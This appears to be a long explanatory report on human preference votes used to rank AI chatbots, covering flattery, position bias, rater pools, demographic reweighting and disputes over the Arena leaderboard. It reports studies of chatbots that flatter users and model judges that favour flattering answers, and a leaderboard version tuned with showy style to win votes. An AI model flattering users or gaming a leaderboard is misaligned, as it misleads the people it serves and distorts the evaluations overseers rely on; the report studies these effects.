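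People shown Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs chose the more flattering answer about half the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this result rules out a strong preference for flattery but not a mild one.

In both earlier experiments, the voters judged flattery aimed at someone else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues put participants in the user's position in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute and a chatbot's reply, and answered as if they were the user. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that endorsed the user's behavior or one that didn't.

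Participants rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality in both experiments and trusted the flattering chatbot more. They also became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, so the replies they rated higher were probably worse for them. Each person saw only one version, so the 9% can't be converted into a share of pairwise votes.

The newest evidence, from Meta, suggests that agreeing with the user usually has only a small effect on actual votes, and that the effect varies by dataset. For *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its judgments matched people's about 92% of the time. The table leaves out pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable, the most common result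 in all three datasets.

| Dataset | Who voted | More agreeable answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users, on their own questions | 59% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers acting as the user | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% |

Much of this preference was for justified agreement, such as confirming a correct fact. The datasets differed most when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged wrong. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

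One would expect that pattern if flattery mainly sways the person it is aimed at. But the datasets also differ in their questions, chatbots and instructions, and some of these groups may contain little more than 100 pairs.

### Position on the screen

Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that voters favored one side. The answer labeled A won 49.94% of the votes on Compar:IA. If 1% of voters had always chosen A, it would have won about 700 votes more than half. But Zilinskas and colleagues describe the dataset's construction as balanced. If that means its compilers reassigned the labels A and B, readers can infer little from the even split about where the answers appeared on the screen.

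To test whether position sways a vote, researchers can show a person the same pair again with the sides swapped. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, avoided doing this with people because they might remember the sentences or their earlier choice. Researchers can instead show each order to different people. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), a study of answers that models write from retrieved documents, explains that if position matters, people who saw the same order should agree with each other more than people who saw different orders.

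Shuffling the sides also limits the damage from any position bias. Suppose 10% of votes always go to the left answer and 70% of the rest go to A. With the sides shuffled, A wins 68% of all votes. The margin shrinks slightly, but A still wins, and more votes make the result more certain.

Researchers can't shuffle length or tone in this way, because a long answer is long for every voter. More votes also can't remove a preference that most voters share. If flattery sways only the user being flattered, votes from other people could remove its effect, but they may know less about what the user needed.

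### Crowd workers and experts

A crowd and a panel of experts can choose the same winner by different margins. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested *PrefGen*, a method of generating images to suit one person's taste. Fifteen visual design experts saw images a user had liked and chose which of two new images better fit that user's taste. They chose PrefGen's image more than 63% of the time against each rival method. When 50 Prolific workers made 900 comparisons, PrefGen won between 79% and 97% of the time.

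Mo and colleagues call the trends in the two groups highly consistent and suggest that crowd workers relied more on first impressions of color and style. If so, the workers' wider margins may only mean that they used the same quick cue, and aren't stronger evidence for PrefGen. The crowd's votes also give little evidence of how the other methods rank. PrefGen beat four of its six rivals between 88% and 91% of the time, and with about 150 votes on each, the differences among those four could be due to chance.

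Experts and lay readers sometimes disagreed sharply about creative writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared excerpts by trained writers with AI imitations of an author's style. When the AI worked only from a prompt with examples, experts preferred the human writing, and their preference rate differed from lay readers' by 38.7 percentage points. A gap that wide can easily put the two groups on opposite sides of 50%, in which case the winner depends on which group votes.

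After the AI was further trained on the author's books, both groups preferred its writing, and the gap between them fell to 6.7 points. Experts shifted 44.9 points toward the AI, and lay readers 12.9. The researchers suggest that training removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that experts had used to recognize AI text.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found a similar pattern in 10,920 judgments by 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers. The readers with writing training had an estimated 58% chance of preferring the further-trained AI's text for quality, compared with 70% for the others. So experts and crowds who agree about one set of outputs may not agree about the next. When they do agree, it may be only because neither group can see a flaw that experts would have noticed in earlier outputs.

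Studies of ratings often find larger differences between crowd workers and experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the median weighted kappa between the two groups' ratings was only 0.33. The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. The researchers suggest that workers gave speakers credit for good intentions, while experts looked at what the speakers had written.

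*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that the crowd's median ratings of summaries had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.35 with expert ratings of consistency. A negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. The model judge Gemma 3 reached 0.65 for consistency. On fluency, both the crowd and the model judges scored below zero against the experts.

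These figures probably exaggerate how much crowds and experts would disagree in pairwise comparisons, where general leniency doesn't matter. Differences in what people look for, such as intentions or wording, would still cause disagreement.

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* found that neither experts nor crowd workers agreed among themselves well enough to give a reliable verdict in absolute terms. Experts chose the neutral option more often than crowd workers, who tended to avoid it. Whether experts are the right reference also depends on the question. They can better judge whether a medical answer is correct, but their taste in prose doesn't establish what most readers enjoy.

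### Workers who let an AI vote

A worker can copy both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Control tasks are unlikely to catch this, because a capable chatbot will usually get easy comparisons right. The resulting votes may also look careful and consistent.

Workers who submit a model's choices as their own would distort the results where models and people have different preferences. The three model judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, all from 2025 or earlier, chose the more flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. If 30% of workers submitted the choices of a model that picks flattery 80% of the time, the flattering answer would win 59% of the votes, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that people prefer flattery.

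AI votes would also make model judges look more accurate. If a judge agrees with 70% of real human votes and 93% of another model's votes, replacing 30% of the human votes with that model's votes would raise the judge's measured agreement with people to 77%.

Language models may also misjudge what people respond to. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used upvotes to compare answers to the same question, drawing on 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. More popular answers tended to have more emotional appeal, more striking expression and slightly less explicit reasoning. When asked to write more engaging answers, language models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Upvotes aren't pairwise votes, and they depend partly on how many people see an answer, but the mismatch is another reason not to treat a model's choice as a worker's.

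### What the tested remedies changed

Asking about each quality separately can make people pay more attention to it. In Hosking and colleagues' experiments, workers who checked an answer for specific errors before scoring it gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. But they didn't judge each quality fully independently. When shown an answer to a different request, workers also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the request. They seem to have found these faults because they had already decided the answer was bad. Crowd workers who rated summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance also failed to separate the four, according to *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*.

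Statistical adjustment leaves the votes as they are and tries to remove the effect of style from the ranking. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

odds that A beats B = (p_A / p_B) × e^(γΔ)

Here Δ is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as bold text, and γ is how strongly that feature predicts the vote. If A wins only as often as its extra bold text predicts, the two chatbots get equal scores. But if the bold text marks a better-organized answer, the adjustment removes some of A's real advantage. On Compar:IA, adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places but did not bring the ranking measurably closer to the results of capability tests.

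Another approach corrects the reward model that learns from the votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded, flattering or vague version was labeled the loser. Reward models then disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on a general test of reward models held steady. The method works only for features researchers have already identified as a problem.

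Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers before the text that a preference model scored. This made the model choose truthful answers more often, but still much less often than a perfect judge would have.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to filter out ordinary users who vote at random. Control tasks don't work for these users because they write their own questions, so the company shows each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model and tracks how often the user picks the stronger one. Like Aczel and colleagues' model, the filter treats each vote as either a real judgment or a coin flip. If attentive users pick the stronger model 70% of the time and one user picks it 60% of the time, about half of that user's votes are real judgments. Cai and Li report that training on votes from the more attentive users improved the model.

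The estimate needs many votes per person, because over ten votes chance alone typically moves a user's rate by 16 percentage points. Like the reliability models described earlier, the filter can misclassify unusual taste as carelessness. It would also keep a user who always picks the longer answer, as long as the stronger model writes longer answers.

Better training and pay might help with errors that take time to find. Hosking and colleagues recommend a selected pool of trained annotators with incentives for careful work, but they didn't test one. Their results show that letting workers look up facts isn't enough when they have only a few minutes for each pair.

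## Whose preferences the votes represent

Most comparison datasets don't record who voted, so no one can check whether other voters would have produced a different ranking. Four recent projects did record it. Three had people judge chatbot answers, and one had them judge photos of city streets.

### Who voted, and how researchers found them

HUMAINE has the most voters of the four. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in the US and UK chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two anonymous chatbots at once. They picked the better chatbot, or called a tie, on five questions. This produced 119,890 judgments from about 24,000 comparisons of 28 models. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people for each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access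 to the people who voted and would gain customers if developers decided they needed balanced panels.

University researchers led PRISM, though they also recruited through Prolific. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries write to up to four models at once and rate each answer on a slider. They later turned the ratings into pairwise wins. In the US and UK, they matched samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they set quotas by country and balanced gender where they could.

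Meta's Community Alignment dataset has the most comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired 3,603 people through a data-labeling platform to choose the best of four answers. They balanced a subset of 2,215 people by age, gender and ethnicity. They call this subset "balanced" and use "representative" only for a separate survey of 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited to match each country's population on more attributes.

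For *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (2025), Quintana, Gu and colleagues paid a market-research company to find 200 people in each of five places to compare street photos. Each person made 50 comparisons, five for each of ten questions such as which street looks safer. The dataset is called SPECS.

| | HUMAINE | PRISM | Community Alignment | SPECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
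| Countries | US, UK | 75, by birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Chile, Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore, US |
| Quotas or targets | Age, ethnicity, politics | Census match in US and UK, country quotas elsewhere | Age, gender, ethnicity (subset) | Age, gender, and income in three places |
| Voters | 23,404 | 1,500 | 3,603 | 1,000 |
| Votes | About 24,000 comparisons, five questions each | 68,371 rated answers | 233,319 comparisons | 50,000 comparisons |
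| Difference between groups | Average shift of 2.8 places by age | Shifts of up to 7 places by region | Not built to rank models | Eight significant differences in average scores |

### How much of the difference between groups is real

In HUMAINE, model rankings varied most with age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

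Some of this movement is noise, because many lower-ranked models were too close to separate and their order would change even between two random groups of voters. But noise probably doesn't explain why age mattered most. HUMAINE divided people into fewer groups by age than by ethnicity or politics, so the age groups should have been at least as large and their rankings at least as steady.

PRISM's larger shifts are weaker evidence. One version of Meta's Llama model ranked seven places lower among people from Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among people from Africa. But each region had only about 110 to 120 participants, and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy. The regional labels are also misleading, because about three-quarters of the African participants were born in South Africa and over 40% of the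 Asian ones were born in Israel.

Groups may also rank models differently because they ask about different things. In PRISM, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Rankings also changed with the topic. The model Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. HUMAINE's participants also chose their own topics, so the gap between age groups may partly reflect what they asked. Giving every group the same prompts would separate the effect of their preferences from the effect of what they ask about.

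The street survey found few differences between demographic groups. Quintana and colleagues tested five attributes (gender, age, income, education and ethnicity) on ten questions, in each of five places and in all places combined, which allows up to 300 tests. They found eight significant results at their threshold of 5%. Chance alone would produce about 15 in 300 tests, or seven or eight if small samples ruled out half of them.

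Their test could also have missed real disagreements. It compared the groups' average scores across the photos, but the scores are relative, because one photo's win is another's loss. Two groups could rank the photos in opposite orders and still have the same average. Comparing the groups' scores photo by photo would be a better test.

Groups may differ in their preferences even when a study finds no significant differences between them. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) reports no significant overall effect of location, language or experience on whether people preferred AI answers modified to reduce risks. Yet speakers of South Asian languages were an estimated 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the modified answers. Such a large estimate without a significant overall effect suggests the study was too small to establish whether the groups differ.

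### The balanced street survey and Place Pulse

Place Pulse 2.0 is a much larger collection of votes on street photos. According to *Deep Learning the City* (2016), 81,630 volunteers made 1.1 million comparisons of 110,988 photos through an online game. Quintana and colleagues compared their survey with this dataset to see whether a model built on volunteers' votes would match the judgments of a balanced panel.

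The researchers compared the two sets of votes indirectly, by having a model trained on Place Pulse score their own 400 photos. The model's median scores were 15% to 70% higher than the panel's for qualities such as safety and beauty, and up to 32% lower for how boring a street looked. They concluded that a single global model may give distorted results for a particular city.

However, the model and the survey used different scales. The model was trained on only the top and bottom 5% of Place Pulse photos, and its score was the probability that a photo belonged to the top group, multiplied by ten. The survey scored each photo against the other photos in the survey, so a typical photo should score near the middle no matter how beautiful people found the streets. The medians could therefore differ even if the volunteers and the panel had the same tastes. To find out whether their tastes differ,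 researchers would need to have a balanced panel vote on Place Pulse's own pairs.

### Reweighting a panel to match a population

To check a sample, researchers compare the share of each group in it with that group's share in a census or other reference data. If the shares differ, they can give more weight to votes from groups with too few people. This is called post-stratification, and in its simplest form each vote gets the weight

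weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the panel

Suppose 2,000 people compare chatbots X and Y. Of these, 1,400 are under 45 and 600 are older, but the population is split evenly between the two age groups.

| | Under 45 | 45 and over | Overall vote for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer X | 60% | 35% | |
| Share of panel | 70% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Share of population | 50% | 50% | 47.5% |

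X wins the raw vote. After reweighting, each younger person's vote counts as 0.71 votes and each older person's as 1.67, and Y wins. Both results are a little more than two standard errors from an even split, so a researcher who saw only the raw votes would have confidently picked the wrong winner. X wins only if people under 45 make up more than 60% of the population.

How much reweighting matters depends on how far apart the groups are:

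change in the result = change in a group's share × gap between the groups

Here the correction moves the result by 20% × 25 points, or 5 points. If the two age groups had differed by only 4 points, the same correction would have moved it by less than one point.

Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because it then depends more on fewer people. In this example, the weighted votes are about as informative as 1,680 equally weighted ones.

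Petrova and colleagues reweight the models' scores instead of individual votes. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot a general score θ and an adjustment u for each age, ethnic and political group. The score for the whole population is then

θ + (1/√3) × Σ (group's share of the population × u)

where the sum covers all the groups, and the factor 1/√3 keeps three attributes combined on the same scale as one. The model pulls the adjustments toward zero, most strongly where votes are scarce. This prevents wild estimates but can hide a real difference in a small group.

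HUMAINE needs this step because its groups were balanced rather than sized in proportion to the population. Recruiting as many people from a small minority as from the majority makes the two groups easier to compare, but gives the minority too much influence on a pooled ranking. Petrova and colleagues say their weights come from census data, but neither the US nor the UK census includes questions about party politics, so the political weights must have another source.

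### Small groups and unreliable labels

A panel can match the population on each attribute separately but not on combinations of them. For example, it can have the right share of women and of people over 65 but hardly any women over 65. Kirk and colleagues found such gaps when they compared PRISM's US and UK samples with census tables that combine age, ethnicity and gender. The US sample had too many white and middle-aged people.

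They tried to fix this by selecting a subset of participants to match census proportions. That reduced the US sample from 297 usable participants to 230 and the UK sample from 283 to 243, and some groups were still off by as much as 7 percentage points. Part of the problem was that targets could be fractions of a person, such as 0.83 for Black women aged 18 to 24. Other groups had no participants at all, which weighting cannot correct.

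Larger studies have the same problem when they divide participants by several attributes at once. HUMAINE's age, ethnic and political categories form 96 combinations across the two countries, with a median of 105 comparisons each. Black supporters of Reform UK have only 26, even with all ages combined. The study's 28 models form 378 pairs, so 26 comparisons cover at most 7% of them.

Petrova and colleagues assume that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. They checked this against how often people called ties, and found that the tie rates for some demographic combinations in the UK differed from the prediction by as much as 8.5 percentage points. Small samples could explain part of that difference. But tie rates are weak evidence of which models people prefer, because two groups can call ties equally often and have opposite favorites.

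Small groups can also make disagreements look larger than they are. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, grouped votes from Chatbot Arena by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two voters would come from language groups with opposite favorites 42% to 47% of the time. But these were the most extreme of 253 pairs, and some groups had only 5 to 20 votes on a pair. If people are evenly split between two models, chance decides which one gets the majority of five votes.

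Demographic labels may be wrong, because participants usually supply their own. PRISM recruited people whose Prolific profiles said they had been born in the country where they lived, but 12% gave different countries of birth and residence in the survey. Some profiles may have been out of date. People may also have a reason to claim to belong to a group that gets more paid work.

As with the wrong age records in IMDB-WIKI-SbS, false labels distort small groups the most. Even if a small share of a large panel wrongly claims to belong to a small group, outsiders can make up much of that group, and its votes will look more like everyone else's.

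### Why a balanced panel may still be unrepresentative

Reweighting works only if panel members vote like people in the same demographic group who never joined. People who take paid online studies may differ from others of the same age, gender and ethnicity. In PRISM, 59% of participants had a university degree and 84% had used a language model, only a year after ChatGPT's release. Some said they had used one in other Prolific studies.

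Suppose people who use chatbots every day choose X 65% of the time and everyone else chooses it 45%. If 20% of the population are daily users, X should get 49% of the vote. But if 60% of the panel are daily users, X gets 57%. Weighting by age won't correct this if daily users are equally overrepresented at every age. Researchers could weight by chatbot use instead, but only if they asked panelists about it and had reliable figures for the population.

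Claims that a ranking is representative depend on what the researchers checked. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, whose company sells such votes, based their claim to represent the world population only on a comparison by continent. A panel could match on continent even if all its Asian voters lived in one country. The researchers also reported voters' ages and genders, but a large share gave no gender or chose another category, and they didn't compare rankings between groups.

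PRISM tests the effect of balance more directly. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups of participants, let each group pick its favorite model, and measured how much other people liked that model. In the US, groups of 100 men tended to pick models that the whole sample liked less than those picked by 100 representative people. Groups of 100 white people tended to pick models that the whole sample liked slightly more than those picked by representative groups, but that non-white people liked less. Representative groups therefore didn't always make the most popular choice, but they better reflected the preferences of non-white people.

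Even a perfectly representative panel can choose only among the answers it sees. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four answers to an everyday question, the answers often expressed much the same values. On average, only 15% of sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Someone who wants a religious answer to a question about grief can't vote for one if all the options are secular, and adding religious voters wouldn't help.

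### Disagreement within groups

A person's group is often a weak predictor of their vote. In the example of X and Y, the two age groups differ by 25 points, a large gap, but two people from the same age group still disagree 47% of the time, compared with 53% for two people from different groups. Age accounts for only about 6% of the variation in votes.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed people in five countries through YouGov and found that preferences varied widely within each country. Participants chose among answers written to reflect opposing values, such as secular or traditional ones, plus a balanced answer and a model's default answer. Each person got a score from 0 to 1 for each pair of opposing values. Scores clustered around the middle, but in every country many people leaned toward each side.

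Part of that spread is probably due to chance, because each score comes from only about seven questions. If everyone had picked at random among the three written answers, scores would still have differed from the midpoint by about 0.15 on average. Repeating the survey with the same people would show how much of the spread reflects lasting differences in values.

### What a single ranking hides

Even a perfectly representative ranking can have a top model that most people wouldn't choose. In PRISM's US sample, people who saw the most popular model with up to three others picked it as their favorite only 45% of the time, though chance alone would give 25%.

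An average can also hide a group that strongly dislikes the winner. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two language groups. Among English speakers, 80% prefer model 1 to model 2, 80% prefer model 2 to model 3, and 80% prefer model 1 to model 3. Spanish speakers split the same way on the first two pairs, but 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle. If 55% of voters speak English, model 1 beats model 3 with 53% of the pooled vote and ranks first, even though 80% of Spanish speakers prefer model 3. If only 45% speak English, the pooled votes also form a cycle and no model beats both others.

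Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing a mix of models that gives the least satisfied group the highest possible win rate. With Chatbot Arena votes, the usual approach selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while theirs selected a mix of four models. On held-out votes from Chatbot Arena and HUMAINE, their approach improved results for the least satisfied groups and modestly worsened them for the most satisfied.

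The mix gives each user a model at random, so no one is sure to get the model they prefer. Where users can choose a model, a shortlist with results for each group would be more useful. A 60-year-old in Britain could then see that Magistral Medium ranked tenth among people of a similar age, which its overall rank wouldn't show.

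## What public voting sites show about rankings in use

Arena, the best-known public site for voting on AI models, takes votes from anyone who visits rather than recruiting voters. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better answer or calls a tie. Arena then ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes.

The site began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena, then became LMArena and later Arena. It now also has rankings for images, video, web search and website building. Constantin (2026) put the total at more than 10 million votes in June 2026 (*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*). In October the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported tens of millions of visitors a month (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*).

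Arena is also a large business. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. Its annualized revenue reached $30 million by its January 2026 funding round and $100 million by June. As Constantin notes, customers pay for what they use, so this revenue could fall quickly. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January. Yupp, a rival voting site, closed in March 2026.

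Some of Arena's customers are therefore the developers whose models it ranks. This gives Arena a reason to keep them happy, but also to protect the ranking's reputation, since few would pay for analyses from a site they didn't trust. The developers have a lot at stake too, as Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the scores were influencing billions of dollars of investment.

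### Visitors bring their own questions

Arena's visitors decide for themselves whether to vote, and they write their own prompts. In most of the paid studies described earlier, researchers chose the voters, and in many they also chose the items and mixed in control tasks. Arena's visitors know what they wanted from an answer, while a crowd worker judging someone else's question has to guess. But there is no recorded answer to check the visitors' votes against, and the mix of prompts depends on who visits.

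*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined that mix as part of an audit of two million votes and 243 models. Most of the lead team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers describe the site's users as leaning toward software developers. One published sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

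The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes on English prompts and 40% on all others. X would win 55% of all votes with the 2023 mix and 51% with the 2025 mix, even though neither the models nor voters' preferences had changed.

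Models that leave the site keep their results from older prompts. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. They simulated the effect of retirement with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When D left before the second kind became common, its old losses to B still counted, and the final ranking differed from the one produced when all four models stayed. The simulation used deliberately large reversals, so it shows that retirement can distort a ranking but not how much it has distorted Arena's.

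Arena had retired or stopped showing about 88% of models with downloadable weights, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Arena replied that it would mark retired models clearly.

### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking. Refitting confirms that the top model changes, but the search could miss a smaller set.

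| Data | Judged by | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | A model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | A model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
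| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. Both votes were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these carry the most weight in a Bradley-Terry ranking. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win is 0.05 more than expected and a loss is 0.95 less, so one loss moves its score about as much as 19 wins.

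Even so, two votes can't move a score far. For a model with 4,000 votes, removing two such losses adds less than half a point on Arena's scale, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes. The two versions of GPT-4 must have been practically level, so ranking first was weak evidence that either was better. The basketball data is also more sensitive to such removals than most of the voting data, even though it records game results rather than votes.

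Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is more robust because experts judged answers to carefully written questions. But the dataset has only six models, and a wide gap between first and second place would make any ranking robust, whoever the judges were. Comparing experts and visitors on the same pairs of models would separate the two explanations.

Huang and colleagues repeated the check on rankings that use margins of error, as Arena's published ranks do. In some cases, the sole leader lost that status after they removed a small share of votes. But their method targets the votes that most affect the ranking, and removing a few votes at random would almost never have that effect.

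### Testing many versions before release

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under temporary names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and ten from Google between January and March. They found none from academic labs. A developer that tests many versions can publish only the highest-scoring one, which may have scored highest because it is better or by chance.

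Singh and colleagues give two simulated estimates of how much this raises a score, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from twenty. Arena estimated a gain of only about 11 points from 50 versions, after 3,000 votes on each.

The estimates are far apart largely because they measure different things. Arena's simulation used identical versions, so any gain came from luck. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about six points when opponents are evenly matched, and the luckiest of 50 identical versions would typically score about 14 points too high. That is close to Arena's figure, and ties would bring it closer. A gain of 50 points from twenty versions requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is too much for luck alone with 3,000 votes per version, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

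*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note giving Arena's side of the dispute, objects to combining the two. It argues that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job, and that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. The point about luck is right as long as the votes keep coming. If luck puts a model's score 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 2,000 votes reduce the excess to about 7 points. The point about helping developers is less convincing, because the best version for Arena's visitors may not be the best for other users, and a developer who submits only one version can't choose between versions.

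Cohere also ran a small test on the live site. It submitted two identical copies of one model without telling Arena, and they scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly answered that the margins of error overlap, since chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 30 points. The result is also mild evidence that the votes are consistent, because two separate groups of visitors unknowingly gave the same model similar scores. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margin of error on that gap is about 34 points, so the difference probably wasn't due to chance.

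Arena and its critics also disagree about who knew private testing was possible. Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed policy that favored a few companies. Arena says it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. A published rule can still favor large companies if smaller ones don't notice it or have fewer versions to test.

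Arena promised to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and to keep the label until the released model had 2,000 new votes. It didn't adopt the critics' main proposal, which was to publish the score of every version tested.

### Who gets the prompts

Each time a model answers on Arena, its developer may receive the prompt, which is useful for training later models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of all comparisons. The highest share for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

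Arena also objected that the critics had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when its own figure was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from which models each side counts as open. The critics' figure, which they now put at 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's count.

Having past prompts helps a developer because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training on such data with three copies of a small Cohere model, using Arena conversations for none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They ran the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with the 30% mix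 and 49.9% with the 70% mix. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with the 30% mix and 65.9% with the 70% mix.

Arena points out that this experiment involved no human votes. The judge was a language model, and the copies may have learned a style that it favored. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a model with the kind of prompts Arena uses and does little for its general knowledge. It doesn't show how many places a model would climb on the live site.

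### Llama 4 and the adjustment for style

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did well on Arena's leaderboard, but it differed from the publicly released model, so people could learn little from its ranking about the model they could download. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data and so competes with free votes, says Meta had tuned this version for the site. In Surge's example, the model answered a simple question about the time with a long response full of bullet points, bold text and emojis.

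The episode suggests that a developer can win votes through style, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from the emojis. Because Arena decides which models answer each prompt, a consistent difference in their win rates is good evidence that visitors prefer one model's answers. But if those answers are longer, friendlier and more accurate, the votes don't show which of these qualities persuaded visitors, who are anonymous and can't be asked afterward. Separating the effects of these qualities requires experiments like those described earlier.

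Arena adjusts its rankings for length and formatting with the method described earlier. When its founders first published an adjusted ranking in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered much more than headers, lists or bold text. The change shows that style and rank were connected, but it doesn't prove that the models that dropped had won unfairly, since longer answers may also be better.

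The adjustment also covers only the features Arena measures, such as bold text, so a developer can still gain votes through flattery or a confident tone.

### Dishonest and careless votes

A public site can't easily tell an honest visitor from someone who votes to make a particular model win. Huang and colleagues describe earlier research in which a few hundred false votes, out of about 1.7 million, were enough to change the top ranks. Researchers have also shown that people can often work out which model wrote an answer, so hiding the models' names gives only partial protection.

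The proposed defenses include requiring visitors to log in, limiting how many votes each can cast and looking for suspicious voting patterns. Each makes cheating harder, but logins may also put off honest visitors. These experiments measure how vulnerable the rankings are, and they aren't evidence that anyone has rigged the current ones.

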